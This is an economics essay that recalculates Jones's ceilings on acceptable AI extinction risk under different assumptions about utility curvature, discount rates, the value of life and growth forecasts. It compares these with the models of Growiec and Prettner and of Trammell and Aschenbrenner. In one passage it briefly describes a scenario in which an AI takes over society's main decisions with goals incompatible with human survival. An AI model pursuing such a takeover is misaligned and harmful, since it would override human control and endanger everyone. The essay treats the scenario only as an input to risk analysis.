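To derive the new ceiling, it helps to keep track of how far utility is below its upper limit. After t years of ordinary growth, consumption is e^(g₀t), and the gap between flow utility and ū is

e^(−(γ−1)g₀t) / (γ − 1).

Discounting this gap at the rate r and adding it up over all future years gives the total shortfall:

S(g₀) = 1 / ((γ − 1)·(r + (γ − 1)g₀)).

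An immediate singularity removes the whole shortfall and brings welfare to its maximum, ū/r. The ceiling is the shortfall divided by that maximum, which works out as

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)·v₀) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)·g₀/r).

This is the no-growth ceiling multiplied by a fraction that depends on ordinary growth. With g₀ and r both at 2%, the fraction is a half for γ = 2, which lowers the ceiling from 14.3% to 7.1%, and a third for γ = 3, which lowers it from 7.7% to 2.6%.

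For each person now alive, maximum welfare at γ = 2 is 7/0.02, or 350 units. Ordinary growth provides 325 units, and a singularity adds the other 25. The largest one-time extinction risk that the singularity can justify is therefore 25/350, or 7.1%.

The ceiling falls because ordinary growth already moves utility toward the same upper limit. With γ = 2, growth of 2% a year halves the remaining gap every 35 years, and with γ = 3 every 17 years. Ordinary growth hardly matters near log utility. At γ = 1.01, the gap takes about 3,500 years to halve, and the ceiling falls only from 94.3% to 93.4%.

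The result also depends on how fast the economy would grow without AI, and 2% may be too optimistic. In slides from February 2026, Jones suggests that electricity, semiconductors and the internet may have kept American growth from slowing, and that AI could be the next technology to do so. If growth without AI would slow to 1%, the singularity ceiling at γ = 2 rises from 7.1% to 9.5%. Even an AI that only kept growth at 2% would then justify a risk of up to 2.6%.

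### Fast growth instead of a singularity

If AI raises growth to some finite rate g, part of the shortfall remains. The ceiling becomes

δ* = (S(g₀) − S(g)) / (ū/r − S(g)).

The table gives the results for Jones's baseline. The entries for 10% growth and for infinite consumption at γ = 1.01, 2 and 3 are his, and the others follow from the same formula. Since the model uses continuous growth rates, an economy that doubles every year has a growth rate of 69%.

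| Consumption after adoption | γ = 1.01 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 4.5% a year | 14.8% | 5.6% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Grows 10% a year | 35.0% | 10.3% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Grows 15% a year | 46.1% | 12.0% | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| Doubles every year | 78.0% | 15.5% | 6.8% | 2.5% |
| Infinite at once | 93.4% | 16.7% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

Permanent 10% growth provides two thirds of a singularity's gain over ordinary growth at γ = 2, and 73% at γ = 3. At γ = 1.01 it provides less than 4%, although even that is enough to justify a 35% extinction risk. Jones's remark that 10% growth would be as good as a singularity is therefore roughly right at the higher values of γ, but not near log utility.

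The row for 4.5% shows that the first few points of extra growth provide much of the gain. At γ = 2, raising growth from 2% to 6% would provide half of the gain from the singularity.

### The 2026 dispute over growth rates

People disagree about how fast AI will make the economy grow. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, collect some of the bolder predictions. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of 10% to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* mentions 30% or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to expect doublings of the economy in the 2030s.

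The economists Moll and Imas think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline but stress that the uncertainty is enormous. They point out that even 4.7% growth would double incomes in 15 years, which would be a huge change.

Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep improving very quickly, and they accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion. They object that several things would all have to go right. Automation would have to spread fast through the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on whatever had been automated. Firms would need buyers for the extra output and reasons to invest. AI would also have to automate research without causing cyber incidents that destroyed much of the value. Moll and Imas have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every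 year through 2033.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, describes three scenarios. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP growth rises to 15% a year. The paper does not assign probabilities to the scenarios. Moll and Imas cite it in support of their own view because growth in the two milder scenarios stays well within single digits.

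Jones, a co-author, has been a paid employee of the company since 30 June 2026, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), a Chinese translation of his latest article. SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* reports that he is on leave from Stanford to join the institute. He calculated his ceilings before he took the job. The scenarios paper leaves out catastrophic risks, so it contains no new ceiling to compare with his earlier ones.

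In Jones's model with γ = 2, permanent growth of 4.5% justifies an extinction risk of up to 2.9%, and permanent growth of 15% justifies up to 5.6%. Growth in excess of the ordinary 2% is about five times as large in the second case, but the ceiling is less than twice as high. Curvature matters more than the growth rate here, since someone who expects 15% growth and has γ = 3 should accept less risk than someone who expects 4.5% and has γ = 2. The growth forecast matters much more near log utility, where the same two rates give ceilings of about 15% and 46%.

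These figures depend on both growth rates being permanent, which neither side claims. Moll and Imas say nothing about the economy of 2080, and the Anthropic Institute's scenarios stop in 2030. In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. If consumption rose by 32% at once and then went back to growing at 2%, the ceiling would be 1.8% at γ = 2 and 1.1% at γ = 3. In the middle scenario, GDP in 2030 is 8.3% higher, and the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 0.6% at γ = 2.

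An average can also hide losses for some workers. In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs are 34% higher. If those differences lasted and people consumed what they earned, workers in other jobs could accept an extinction risk of up to 1.9% at γ = 2. Workers in cognitive jobs would be worse off even if AI were perfectly safe, so they could accept no risk. Redistributing the gains could change this, and Jones's model in effect assumes such redistribution by giving everyone the same consumption.

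GDP may also understate the gain from AI because, as Moll and Imas note, it may miss some of AI's benefits to people. The planner cares about utility, so modest GDP growth could come with a larger gain in utility than the table implies.

### When the gains come late

For γ of 2 or more, most of the gain comes in the early years, when people are furthest from the upper limit and the planner discounts least. If AI raised growth to 10% for 15 years and growth then fell back to 2%, the ceiling at γ = 2 would be 4.1%, compared with 4.9% if growth stayed at 10% forever. If growth were 4.5% for 15 years and 10% from then on, the ceiling would be 3.6%. Moll and Imas's claim about the next 10 to 15 years therefore concerns the period that matters most for the ceiling, even if they say nothing about what comes later.

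The timing of the danger matters as well. The 2023 model can show roughly what happens if, as Jones argues in his latest article, AI's benefits come later than some of its risks. Suppose society takes the whole extinction risk now, but the singularity arrives only after T more years of ordinary growth. The gain then shrinks by the factor

e^(−(r + (γ−1)g₀)·T).

At γ = 2 the gain loses 4% of its value with each year of delay, and at γ = 3 it loses 6%. A singularity 30 years away justifies a risk today of up to 2.3% at γ = 2, compared with 7.1% without the delay, and up to 0.4% at γ = 3, compared with 2.6%.

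If the extinction risk also came 30 years from now, the largest risk the people alive then could justify would be 3.9% at γ = 2. This is higher than 2.3% because they would get the reward as soon as they took the risk. It is lower than today's 7.1% because after 30 years of growth they would be richer and have less to gain.

A slow acceleration in growth justifies much less extinction risk than any of Jones's original scenarios. In the translated article, Jones looks 25 to 30 years ahead and says that growth might exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automated nearly all the weak links in the economy. If growth stayed at 2% for 25 years and then rose permanently to 5%, the highest acceptable risk today would be 1.2% at γ = 2.

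### Why the ceiling falls to zero as discounting disappears

The formula for a singularity also implies that the ceiling goes to zero as the planner gives more and more weight to the distant future, because (γ − 1)·g₀/r grows without limit as r falls towards zero. This holds for every γ above one.

| Effective discount rate r | γ = 1.01 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.0% | 20.8% | 10.2% | 4.3% |
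| 2% (Jones's baseline) | 93.4% | 16.7% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 0.55% | 91.0% | 8.9% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 78.6% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 31.4% | 0.2% | 0.07% | 0.02% |

Jones reports the 0.55% row for γ = 1.01, 2 and 3. He compares the effect to the argument of *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill's book about the moral importance of future generations.

Reaching the upper limit on utility early is worth only a finite amount, while extinction would lose all the years humanity would otherwise have had, and that future is not finite. Ordinary growth closes the gap in utility exponentially, so even without discounting, the total shortfall is only 1/((γ − 1)²·g₀). At γ = 2 this is 50 units per person, the same as about seven years of life at the upper limit.

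So a planner with γ = 2 who does not discount and expects a stable population should accept an expected loss of at most about seven years of humanity's future. If people would otherwise survive for another 1,000 years, the largest acceptable extinction risk is about 0.7%. If they would survive for a million years, it is about seven in a million.

This reasoning is weaker when γ is close to one. At γ = 1.01, a singularity is worth about 4,700 years of life at the upper limit of utility, because ordinary growth would take so long to approach that limit. Greater patience (a lower r) reduces the ceiling substantially only once r is about as small as (γ − 1)·g₀, which is 2% at γ = 2 but 0.02% at γ = 1.01. When γ is one or less, the singularity ceiling stays at 100%.

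At the other extreme, a very impatient planner gives little weight to the future growth that would have come anyway, so the ceiling approaches the no-growth figure, which is 14.3% at γ = 2. No discount rate gives a singularity a higher ceiling at this γ and v₀.

The choice of discount rate depends partly on whose welfare counts. If the planner includes everyone who will ever live and the population is stable, r is pure time preference. At the baseline of 2%, the planner then counts the welfare of people living 100 years from now at about 14% of its full value. Many philosophers would object to that. A planner who gave every generation equal weight would have an r of zero and accept no risk.

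For a person who cares only about their own life, r is pure time preference plus their annual chance of dying. If both are 1%, r is also 2%, so Jones's ceilings of 7.1% and 2.6% apply without any concern for future generations. Such a person's r cannot fall below their death rate, so even with no time preference they would accept a risk of at most 4.8% at γ = 2 and 1.5% at γ = 3.

The very low ceilings in the table thus come from caring about people not yet born. They also depend on the assumption that AI doesn't change lifespans. If AI lowers the death rate, more patience can raise the ceiling instead of lowering it.

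### How Jones has restated the result

Jones has since shortened the result for talks. His slides from August 2025 give the acceptable risk as 33% under log utility and "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), a slide deck from October, uses the same wording. Neither number quite fits the model with a one-time risk. The 33% comes from his other model, in which the danger builds up while AI is in use. The nearest figure in the one-time model is 35%, for γ = 1.01. At γ = 3 the ceiling for 10% growth is 1.9%, but at γ = 2 it is 4.9%, more than twice the figure in the slides.

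The ceilings are much less prominent in Jones's most recent work on the subject. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* appeared in the summer issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, and Taylor (2026), the journal's managing editor, reprints the issue's abstracts in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*. The article's abstract gives no ceiling, and neither do the February slides for the article, in which Jones asks how much society should spend on making AI safer.

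He starts from the $10 million value of a life. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, provided the money removed the risk. He compares this with the Covid pandemic, when by his estimate the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Nobody knows how well safety spending works, so in practice he suggests spending less, about $100 billion, or a third of 1% of American GDP.

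In the August slides, Jones tries to include that uncertainty by running 10 million simulations. The extinction risk without any spending ranges from 0 to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove ranges from none to all. Even when people care only about themselves, the best level of spending averages about 8% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the simulations because the risk is too small or spending reduces it too little.

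A 1% risk is below the ceiling for 10% growth at both γ = 2 and γ = 3, so adopting AI at that risk is justified in his earlier model. Paying to make the technology safer would still be worthwhile. At γ = 2, raising growth from its ordinary rate to 10% adds about 16.7 units of welfare per person if nothing goes wrong. Removing a 1% chance of extinction adds another 3.4, about a fifth of the gain from faster growth.

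## How the zero point of utility moves the ceiling

Economists who agree on γ can still disagree widely about how much extinction risk to accept, because the limit also depends on v₀, the value of a year of life today. If consumption would otherwise stay constant, infinite consumption justifies extinction odds of at most 1 to (γ − 1)·v₀. Doubling v₀ therefore halves the maximum odds, as does doubling γ − 1.

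| Value of a life-year today, v₀ | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 25% | 14.3% |
| 6 | 25% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| 12 | 14.3% | 7.7% | 4% |

At γ = 2, the gain from infinite consumption is one unit a year whatever v₀ is, but v₀ determines how much people would lose in an extinction. With v₀ = 3, they risk three units to gain one and should accept up to a 25% chance of extinction. With v₀ = 12, they risk twelve units for the same gain, and the ceiling falls to 7.7%.

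If γ is one or less, the ceiling for infinite consumption is 100% whatever the value of v₀, but v₀ still matters for finite gains. Under log utility, an immediate 55-fold rise in consumption justifies a risk of 57% if v₀ is 3, 40% if it is 6 and 25% if it is 12.

With Jones's other inputs unchanged, v₀ = 12 would require a statistical life to be worth $20 million, well above the official American figure. Lower values are easier to defend. In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones lets the value of an American's remaining life vary between 90 and 270 years of consumption. Spread over 40 years, that gives a v₀ between 2.25 and 6.75 and, at γ = 2, a ceiling between 31% and 13%. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2023), which Jones co-wrote, finds that the value of a life-year has averaged nearly three years of consumption across countries since 1960. That average covers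 many places and decades much poorer than the United States is now, so v₀ = 3 may describe the world better than v₀ = 6.

### Why two papers with the same γ disagree

The largest disagreement over the zero point is between Jones on one side and Growiec and Prettner on the other. In Growiec and Prettner's model, an AI takes over the main decisions in society. Either its goals are incompatible with human survival and everyone dies at once, or growth rises permanently above the ordinary 1.75%.

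With a 3% discount rate and 30% growth after the takeover, the highest acceptable risk is 45% for γ = 1, 0.28% for γ = 1.5 and about 0.001% for γ = 2. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.0028% for γ = 1.5, but this is a misprint, since the paper's table and discussion both have 0.28%.) Jones's utility function, with v₀ = 6 and the same growth and discount rates, gives 59%, 16% and 7.8%. The two approaches give fairly close results at γ = 1 (log utility), but differ by a factor of almost 7,000 at γ = 2.

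The reason is that each sets zero utility at a different level of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set it at a subsistence minimum and measure today's consumption, C₀, in multiples of that minimum. They do not report C₀, so the numbers that follow are back-calculated from their table and do not appear in their paper.

Under log utility, with discount rate ρ, growth g₀ without AI and growth g with it, the ceiling in their model is

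δ* = (g − g₀) / (ρ·log C₀ + g).

For this to equal their 45.36%, log C₀ must be about 10.76, which makes C₀ about 47,000. The same C₀ also reproduces their results for γ = 1.5 and γ = 2. With their utility function, the value of a life-year is

v₀ = (C₀^(γ−1) − 1)/(γ − 1), or log C₀ if γ = 1.

A year of life is therefore worth about 11 years of consumption at γ = 1, 430 at γ = 1.5 and 47,000 at γ = 2. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is about $430,000, $17 million and $1.9 billion. At γ = 2, a worker with 40 years left would want roughly $7.5 million to accept a one-in-10,000 chance of dying on the job, compared with the roughly $1,000 implied by official values of life.

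If today's consumption is $40,000, the subsistence minimum is 85 cents a year, which is too little to live on. Growiec and Prettner may have entered American consumption in dollars, which would put the minimum at one dollar a year. The table shows that a more realistic minimum changes the results a great deal, even with the same growth and discount rates.

| Where utility is zero | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
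|---|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner: today's consumption divided by 47,000 | 45% (v₀ = 11) | 0.28% (v₀ = 430) | 0.001% (v₀ = 47,000) |
| The same function with a minimum of $1,000 a year | 69% (v₀ = 3.7) | 9.9% (v₀ = 11) | 1.4% (v₀ = 39) |
| Jones: wherever makes v₀ equal to 6 | 59% | 16% | 7.8% |

Jones holds the value of life fixed and lets the zero point move with γ. Growiec and Prettner hold the zero point fixed, so the value of life changes with γ instead. Raising γ then lowers their ceiling both by reducing the gain from consumption and by increasing the loss from death, and the larger loss accounts for most of the fall. They write that their cautious conclusion changes "only if one allows for unbounded flow utility", but this is wrong if life is valued at the level estimated from American wages. At γ = 1.5, utility has an upper limit, yet the ceiling with v₀ = 6 is still 16%.

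One could defend a very high v₀ by arguing that extinction is much worse than the same number of separate deaths. Growiec and Prettner lean toward this view, noting that a population can recover from individual deaths by having children but cannot recover from extinction, so humanity may reasonably be more averse to extinction. But they suggest accounting for this greater aversion through the discount rate, and their life values are not based on it. Getting their figures from v₀ = 6 would require extinction to be about 70 times as bad as the sum of everyone's deaths at γ = 1.5, and almost 8,000 times as bad at γ = 2. They also warn that applying CRRA utility to extinction risk is largely unexplored and that readers should treat the results with caution.

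Their results for log utility are more robust. Again with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption in every future year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With v₀ = 6, the figure is still 80%. The 87.5% cut sounds less extreme because a society growing at 30% a year would make it up in about seven years. In the first year, however, it would leave the average American with $5,000.

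### Lives below the zero point

Jones's calibration matches how Americans trade money against risk, but it implies that people below a certain income would be better off dead. That income, the zero point, is $5,700 a year at γ = 2 and $2,500 at γ = 1.5, but only about $99 under log utility. A planner who took the formula literally would count the painless extinction of very poor people as an improvement, even if AI offered nothing in return.

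Many people live below these levels. *Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"* (Jones and Klenow, 2016) lists the value of a 40-year-old's remaining life in 13 countries, both in dollars and in years of consumption. Dividing the dollar value by the number of years gives annual consumption per person at the time of the surveys, most of them from the 2000s. It was about $2,100 in India and $2,700 in China and Indonesia, between 6% and 8% of the American level in the same table. The zero point for γ = 2 is 14% of American consumption, so the average person in all three countries was well below it.

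China in particular has become much richer since then, but the World Bank still counts roughly 800 million people below its extreme-poverty line of $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year, after adjusting for local prices. More than 40% of humanity lives on less than $8.30 a day, or about $3,000 a year. With γ = 2 and v₀ = 6, the formula implies that all these people would be better off dead. At γ = 1.5, it still implies this for everyone in extreme poverty and for many others. The comparison is rough because household surveys often miss some consumption, but the error is too small to make γ = 2 plausible.

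Jones and Klenow ran into the same problem. They report that some of their parameter values gave negative flow utility to some people in the poorest countries, and they accept that this may understate welfare there. They add that a person can have negative utility in some periods and still have a life worth living overall. That argument can cover a bad year or a poor childhood, but not a life in which utility is always below zero.

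They also suggest checking the method against estimates of the value of life in very poor countries, and cite one by Michael Kremer and colleagues. That study estimated the value of preventing a child's death at between $769 and $3,006, based on what households in rural Kenya would give up for clean water. The value is positive, so these families did not regard life as worthless. It is also tiny by American standards, but it probably reflects the families' poverty as much as the value they placed on their children's lives.

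The formula gives strange answers even some way above the zero point. Jones notes Rosen's argument that v should not fall below one, because people would surely give up a year's consumption to be alive to have it. With v₀ = 6, v drops below one at about $270 a year under log utility, $5,600 at γ = 1.5, $11,400 at γ = 2 and $19,200 at γ = 3. Below those levels, a person would accept more than a 1% chance of death for 1% more consumption. At γ = 2, someone living on $8,000 a year has a flow utility of 2, and doubling their consumption would raise it to 4.5. The formula therefore implies that they would accept up to a 56% chance of dying for the doubling, which few people on $8,000 a year seem likely to do.

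### Two ways to repair the function

Defenders of Jones's calibration can reply that the formula applies only to consumption near or above today's American average. His ceilings depend only on utility today, which v₀ fixes, and on how much utility rises as people become richer. Changing the curve below $40,000 would not change them, so the negative utilities there are not an error in the calculation for an average American.

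If we accept this reply, the ceilings describe only people as rich as Americans, while extinction would kill everyone. A planner for the whole world has to assign some utility to the billions of people who consume far less, and the formula does not give them sensible values at γ = 2 or above.

Curvature could also vary with income. Suppose utility is logarithmic up to today's American average and has γ = 2 above it:

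u(c) = 6 + log c if c is at most 1, and u(c) = 7 − 1/c if c is above 1.

The two pieces have the same height and slope where they meet. Utility still has an upper limit of 7, and every ceiling for the average American at γ = 2 stays the same, but the zero point drops from $5,700 to $99. A person at the extreme-poverty line now has a flow utility of about 2.4, so their life is worth living. They still have much more to gain than the average American, so infinite consumption would justify an extinction risk of up to 66% for them, compared with 14.3% for the American.

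This example uses assumed rather than measured values, but it proves that utility can have an upper limit while the American value of life is realistic and lives at low incomes are worth living. A constant γ of 2 can't meet all three conditions. If the zero point is $1,000 a year, as in the earlier table, a year of life is worth 39 years of consumption, more than six times what American wages imply.

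### How much risk poorer people would accept

Jones claims that poorer people would accept more risk. The next table quantifies this using his calibration, giving the largest risk of death that a person would accept for an immediate and permanent doubling of consumption.

| Consumption today | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 9.4% | 5.9% | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| $40,000 | 10.4% | 8.9% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
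| $20,000 | 11.6% | 13.8% | 16.7% | 25% |
| $10,000 | 13.1% | 22.7% | 40% | utility below zero |
| $5,000 | 15.0% | 41.4% | utility below zero | utility below zero |

Higher curvature (γ) makes people less tolerant of extinction risk at $40,000 and above, but more tolerant at $20,000 and below. This happens because every version of the function has the same height and slope at $40,000, the average American's level in these models, and the more curved versions fall faster below that point.

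The gap in acceptable risk between rich and poor depends on the least reliable part of the utility curve. At γ = 2, lowering income from $40,000 to $10,000 raises the acceptable risk from 7.7% to 40%. With the repaired function, which is logarithmic at low incomes, it rises only to 13.1%.

Jones and Klenow's country figures, which assume log utility, also imply that people in richer countries should accept less risk. A 40-year-old's remaining life is worth about 170 years of consumption in the United States, 53 in India and 13 in Malawi. For a single payment of a tenth of a year's consumption, an American should accept a risk of death of about one in 1,700, an Indian one in 530 and a Malawian one in 126. These values come from the utility function and an American value of life, and partly reflect shorter lives in poor countries, so they are not independent evidence for Jones's claim.

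Most of the comparisons between richer and poorer people that Hammitt and colleagues reviewed imply that v does not rise with income, so poor people would accept no more risk than rich people for the same proportional gain. Poor people might still accept more risk for the same number of dollars, since a given sum is a larger share of what they have.

If Jones is right, people with different incomes would disagree about how much of a shared risk to accept. Suppose half of a population consumes $60,000 a year and the other half $20,000, and that AI would double everyone's consumption. At γ = 2, the richer half should accept a risk of up to 5%, and the poorer half up to 16.7%. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare would accept up to 10.5%, compared with 7.7% if everyone consumed the average of $40,000. Inequality therefore raises the planner's ceiling, provided that the poor share in the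 growth. If only the richer half's consumption doubled, the planner's ceiling would fall to 2.9%, and the poorer half would bear the risk of death without gaining anything.

The same difference appears within one society over time, as growth makes people more willing to pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use this effect to argue that faster technological development can sometimes lower the total risk of extinction. Their argument requires that some dangerous technology already exists, so that halting development would still leave some risk. Faster growth then makes society rich enough to spend heavily on protection sooner. Jones's comparison leaves out this benefit because the world without AI has no extinction risk in his model.

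## Risk that continues while AI is in use

In the one-time model, society takes the whole extinction risk on the day it adopts AI. Jones's 2023 paper opens with a different model, in which the risk lasts as long as people use AI. During that time, consumption grows at an annual rate g, and δ is now the extinction risk per year. Society decides how many years, T, to run the AI before shutting it down for good.

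Jones keeps the mathematics simple by letting everything happen at once. Society chooses T, immediately faces all the accumulated risk, and the survivors consume e^(gT) times today's average forever. The chance of survival is e^(−δT), so expected welfare is proportional to

e^(−δT)·u(e^(gT)).

Running the AI a little longer lowers the chance of survival, which costs δ·u(c) for each extra year of use. It also raises consumption, which is worth g·u′(c)·c. The planner should continue as long as the gain is larger:

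g·u′(c)·c > δ·u(c).

Dividing both sides by δ·u′(c)·c leaves g/δ on the left and the value of a life-year, v, on the right. The planner should therefore stop when

v(c) = g/δ.

If AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, society should stop using it once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. A year of life is worth about six years of consumption today, and this value rises as people get richer if γ is one or more.

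| Growth and yearly risk | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, 1% risk | 40 years, 55-fold consumption, 33% total risk | 4.5 years, 1.57-fold, 4% | 2.4 years, 1.27-fold, 2% |
| 10% growth, 2% risk | never used | never used | never used |
| 30% growth, 1% risk | 80 years, 26-billion-fold, 55% | 5.0 years, 4.4-fold, 4.8% | 2.6 years, 2.2-fold, 2.5% |
| 30% growth, 2% risk | 30 years, 8,100-fold, 45% | 2.8 years, 2.3-fold, 5.4% | 1.4 years, 1.5-fold, 2.9% |

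The first two rows are Jones's, and the others follow from the same rule. He chose the yearly risks for illustration and calls them "completely made up".

Whether a planner starts using AI depends on v₀, not on curvature. With v₀ = 6, the growth rate g must be more than six times the yearly risk δ, so at 10% growth every planner refuses a yearly risk above 1.67%. How long the planner continues does depend on curvature. Under log utility, v is 6 + log c, so consumption has to rise 55-fold before v reaches 10. At γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, so a rise of 57% is enough.

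The table shows the total risks the planner would choose, which are lower than the highest risks the planner would accept. Under log utility, a 55-fold rise in consumption would justify a one-time risk of up to 40%, but the planner stops using AI when the total risk reaches 33% because further years of use are not worth the risk they add. Expected utility is then 12% higher than without AI. At γ = 2, stopping at the best point raises expected utility by only 1.4%.

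### Why faster growth barely changes the answer at γ = 2

Tripling growth from 10% to 30% triples g/δ, so the planner can let v rise to 30 instead of 10. At γ = 2, v is roughly proportional to consumption, and the stopping level of consumption rises from 1.57 to 4.43. That is a little over three times as far on a logarithmic scale, but the economy also travels three times as fast. The time in use is

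T = log((g/δ + 1)/7) / g,

which rises only from 4.5 years to 5.0. With a yearly risk of 1%, T is longest at about 17% growth, where it is 5.6 years, and then shrinks. No growth rate, however high, would lead this planner to accept a total risk above 5.4%.

Under log utility, v rises so slowly that the planner can use the extra growth for much longer. AI stays in use for 1/δ − 6/g years, which approaches 100 years as growth increases, and the total risk approaches 63%. After the 80 years shown in the table, each survivor would have about a quadrillion dollars a year, roughly ten times current world output. The formula is unlikely to describe anyone's preferences at that income.

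If γ is slightly below one, the planner may never stop using AI. At γ = 0.9, v rises towards 10 but never reaches it. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, it is therefore always worth continuing for another year, even though continuing forever makes extinction certain.

### When the economy keeps growing after shutdown

In Jones's first model, consumption stays the same forever after shutdown, which makes AI the only way to get richer. Suppose that it grows at an ordinary rate g₀ instead, and that the risk and the gains arrive year by year. Let V(c) be the discounted welfare of a society that shuts the AI down at consumption c. The planner should then continue as long as

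(g − g₀)·V′(c)·c > δ·V(c).

Only growth above the ordinary rate now counts as a gain, and extinction would also destroy the improvements that would have come anyway. If g₀ is zero, the condition is the same as Jones's, so his assumption that everything happens at once did not affect his answer.

With ordinary growth and the effective discount rate both at 2%, this makes a large difference. At 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the log-utility planner runs the AI for 10 years instead of 40 and accepts a total risk of 9.5%. Planners with γ = 2 or 3 no longer use it. At 30% growth, the log-utility planner runs the AI for 70 years, the planner with γ = 2 for 2.4 years, and the planner with γ = 3 for about eight months.

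The curvature of utility now also affects the decision to start using AI. A planner would begin using an AI that delivers 10% growth at a yearly risk of up to 1.1% with log utility, 0.6% with γ = 2 and 0.4% with γ = 3. As in the one-time model, ordinary growth is a better substitute for AI when utility is more curved.

### When stopping is not safe

The analysis so far has assumed that shutting the AI down ends all danger of extinction. But nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer pathogens already exist. Growiec and Prettner point out that a constant risk from such sources, which AI neither raises nor lowers, acts like a higher discount rate. A risk that new technology could remove matters much more.

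If the background risk is 0.1% a year, with γ = 2 and ordinary growth and discounting at 2%, a technology that permanently removed this risk without raising growth would justify a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9%. Permanent 10% growth would justify the same risk. Growiec and Prettner accept that AI might reduce existing dangers by designing vaccines or enforcing disarmament, but they add that it might also increase them, and they think the danger from AI itself is far larger.

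Trammell and Aschenbrenner base their case for faster growth on such existing dangers. In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, they argue that further development can bring protective technologies sooner and make society more willing to pay for safety. The growth rate with the lowest total risk is then typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, faster growth raises both consumption and the chance of survival.

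The December 2024 version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner begins with a case that doesn't require a utility function, in which the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Total risk then depends on how long society spends at each level of technology, and faster progress shortens that time. If progress stops, the yearly risk stays the same forever. At 0.1% a year, the chance of extinction is 63% within 1,000 years and approaches 100% after that.

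This argument favours speed only if more advanced technology eventually becomes safe. If it does not, extinction is certain at any speed, and going faster may just bring it forward.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

The reason to expect falling risk is that life becomes more valuable relative to goods as people get richer, an idea Hall and Jones proposed to explain rising health spending. In *Life and Growth*, Jones applied it to technologies that can kill, and suggested that a richer society might direct more of its inventive effort towards saving lives.

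Aschenbrenner then applied it to extinction in an early paper. He suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing that. He also warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger rises steeply with the size of the economy and research yields less and less. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), inventors in both his model and Jones's choose between ordinary technology and safety technology.

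As the forum post *Summary* explains, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger. He argued that if the worst risks come from new technology instead, the model gives no strong reason to expect them to fall.

The later model with Trammell makes the danger depend on technology. If A is the most that society could consume with its current technology, and x is the share it allows itself, then

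consumption C = A·x, and yearly risk = k·A^α·x^β,

where k is a constant, β is larger than α, and both are positive. Better technology is more dangerous if society uses it to the full. But society can also keep consumption where it was and devote all the new capacity to safety, in which case the risk falls.

While people are poor, the planner sets x to 1 and lets the risk grow. Later the planner gives up a rising share of potential consumption, and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with models in which pollution rises and then falls as a country develops.

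### What γ above one does in this result

Once the planner starts paying for safety, the best yearly risk is

u′(C)·C / (β·V),

where V is the value of humanity's future. As in Jones's stopping rule, the planner is weighing a proportional gain in consumption against the chance of losing everything.

With γ above one, u′(C)·C shrinks exponentially as consumption grows, while V levels off. The yearly risk therefore also shrinks exponentially, its sum over all future years is finite, and humanity has some chance of never destroying itself. Under log utility, u′(C)·C stays constant and V grows linearly, so the yearly risk falls only in proportion to 1/t. The sum of these risks grows without limit, so extinction is eventually certain. With γ below one, the yearly risk settles at a constant level above zero.

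In this model, if technology grows exponentially and the planner always chooses the best policy, long-run survival is possible if and only if γ is above one, because utility then has an upper limit. When consumption grows at a steady rate, u′(C)·C is proportional to the utility society gains each year. A planner with only a finite amount of utility left to gain will accept only a finite amount of risk in total to get it.

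γ above one does not guarantee survival, however. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, γ is 1.5, a year of life is now worth about four years of consumption, and today's extinction risk is 0.1% a year. The risk peaks about 25 years from now and eventually falls by 0.4% a year, which halves it roughly every 170 years. Humanity's chance of never destroying itself is about 65%. Moving all technology forward by ten years raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points.

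If technology kept improving forever but its growth rate faded towards zero, the risk might fall too slowly for survival to be possible. With the simulation's values, survival would require technology to grow faster than the fifth power of time.

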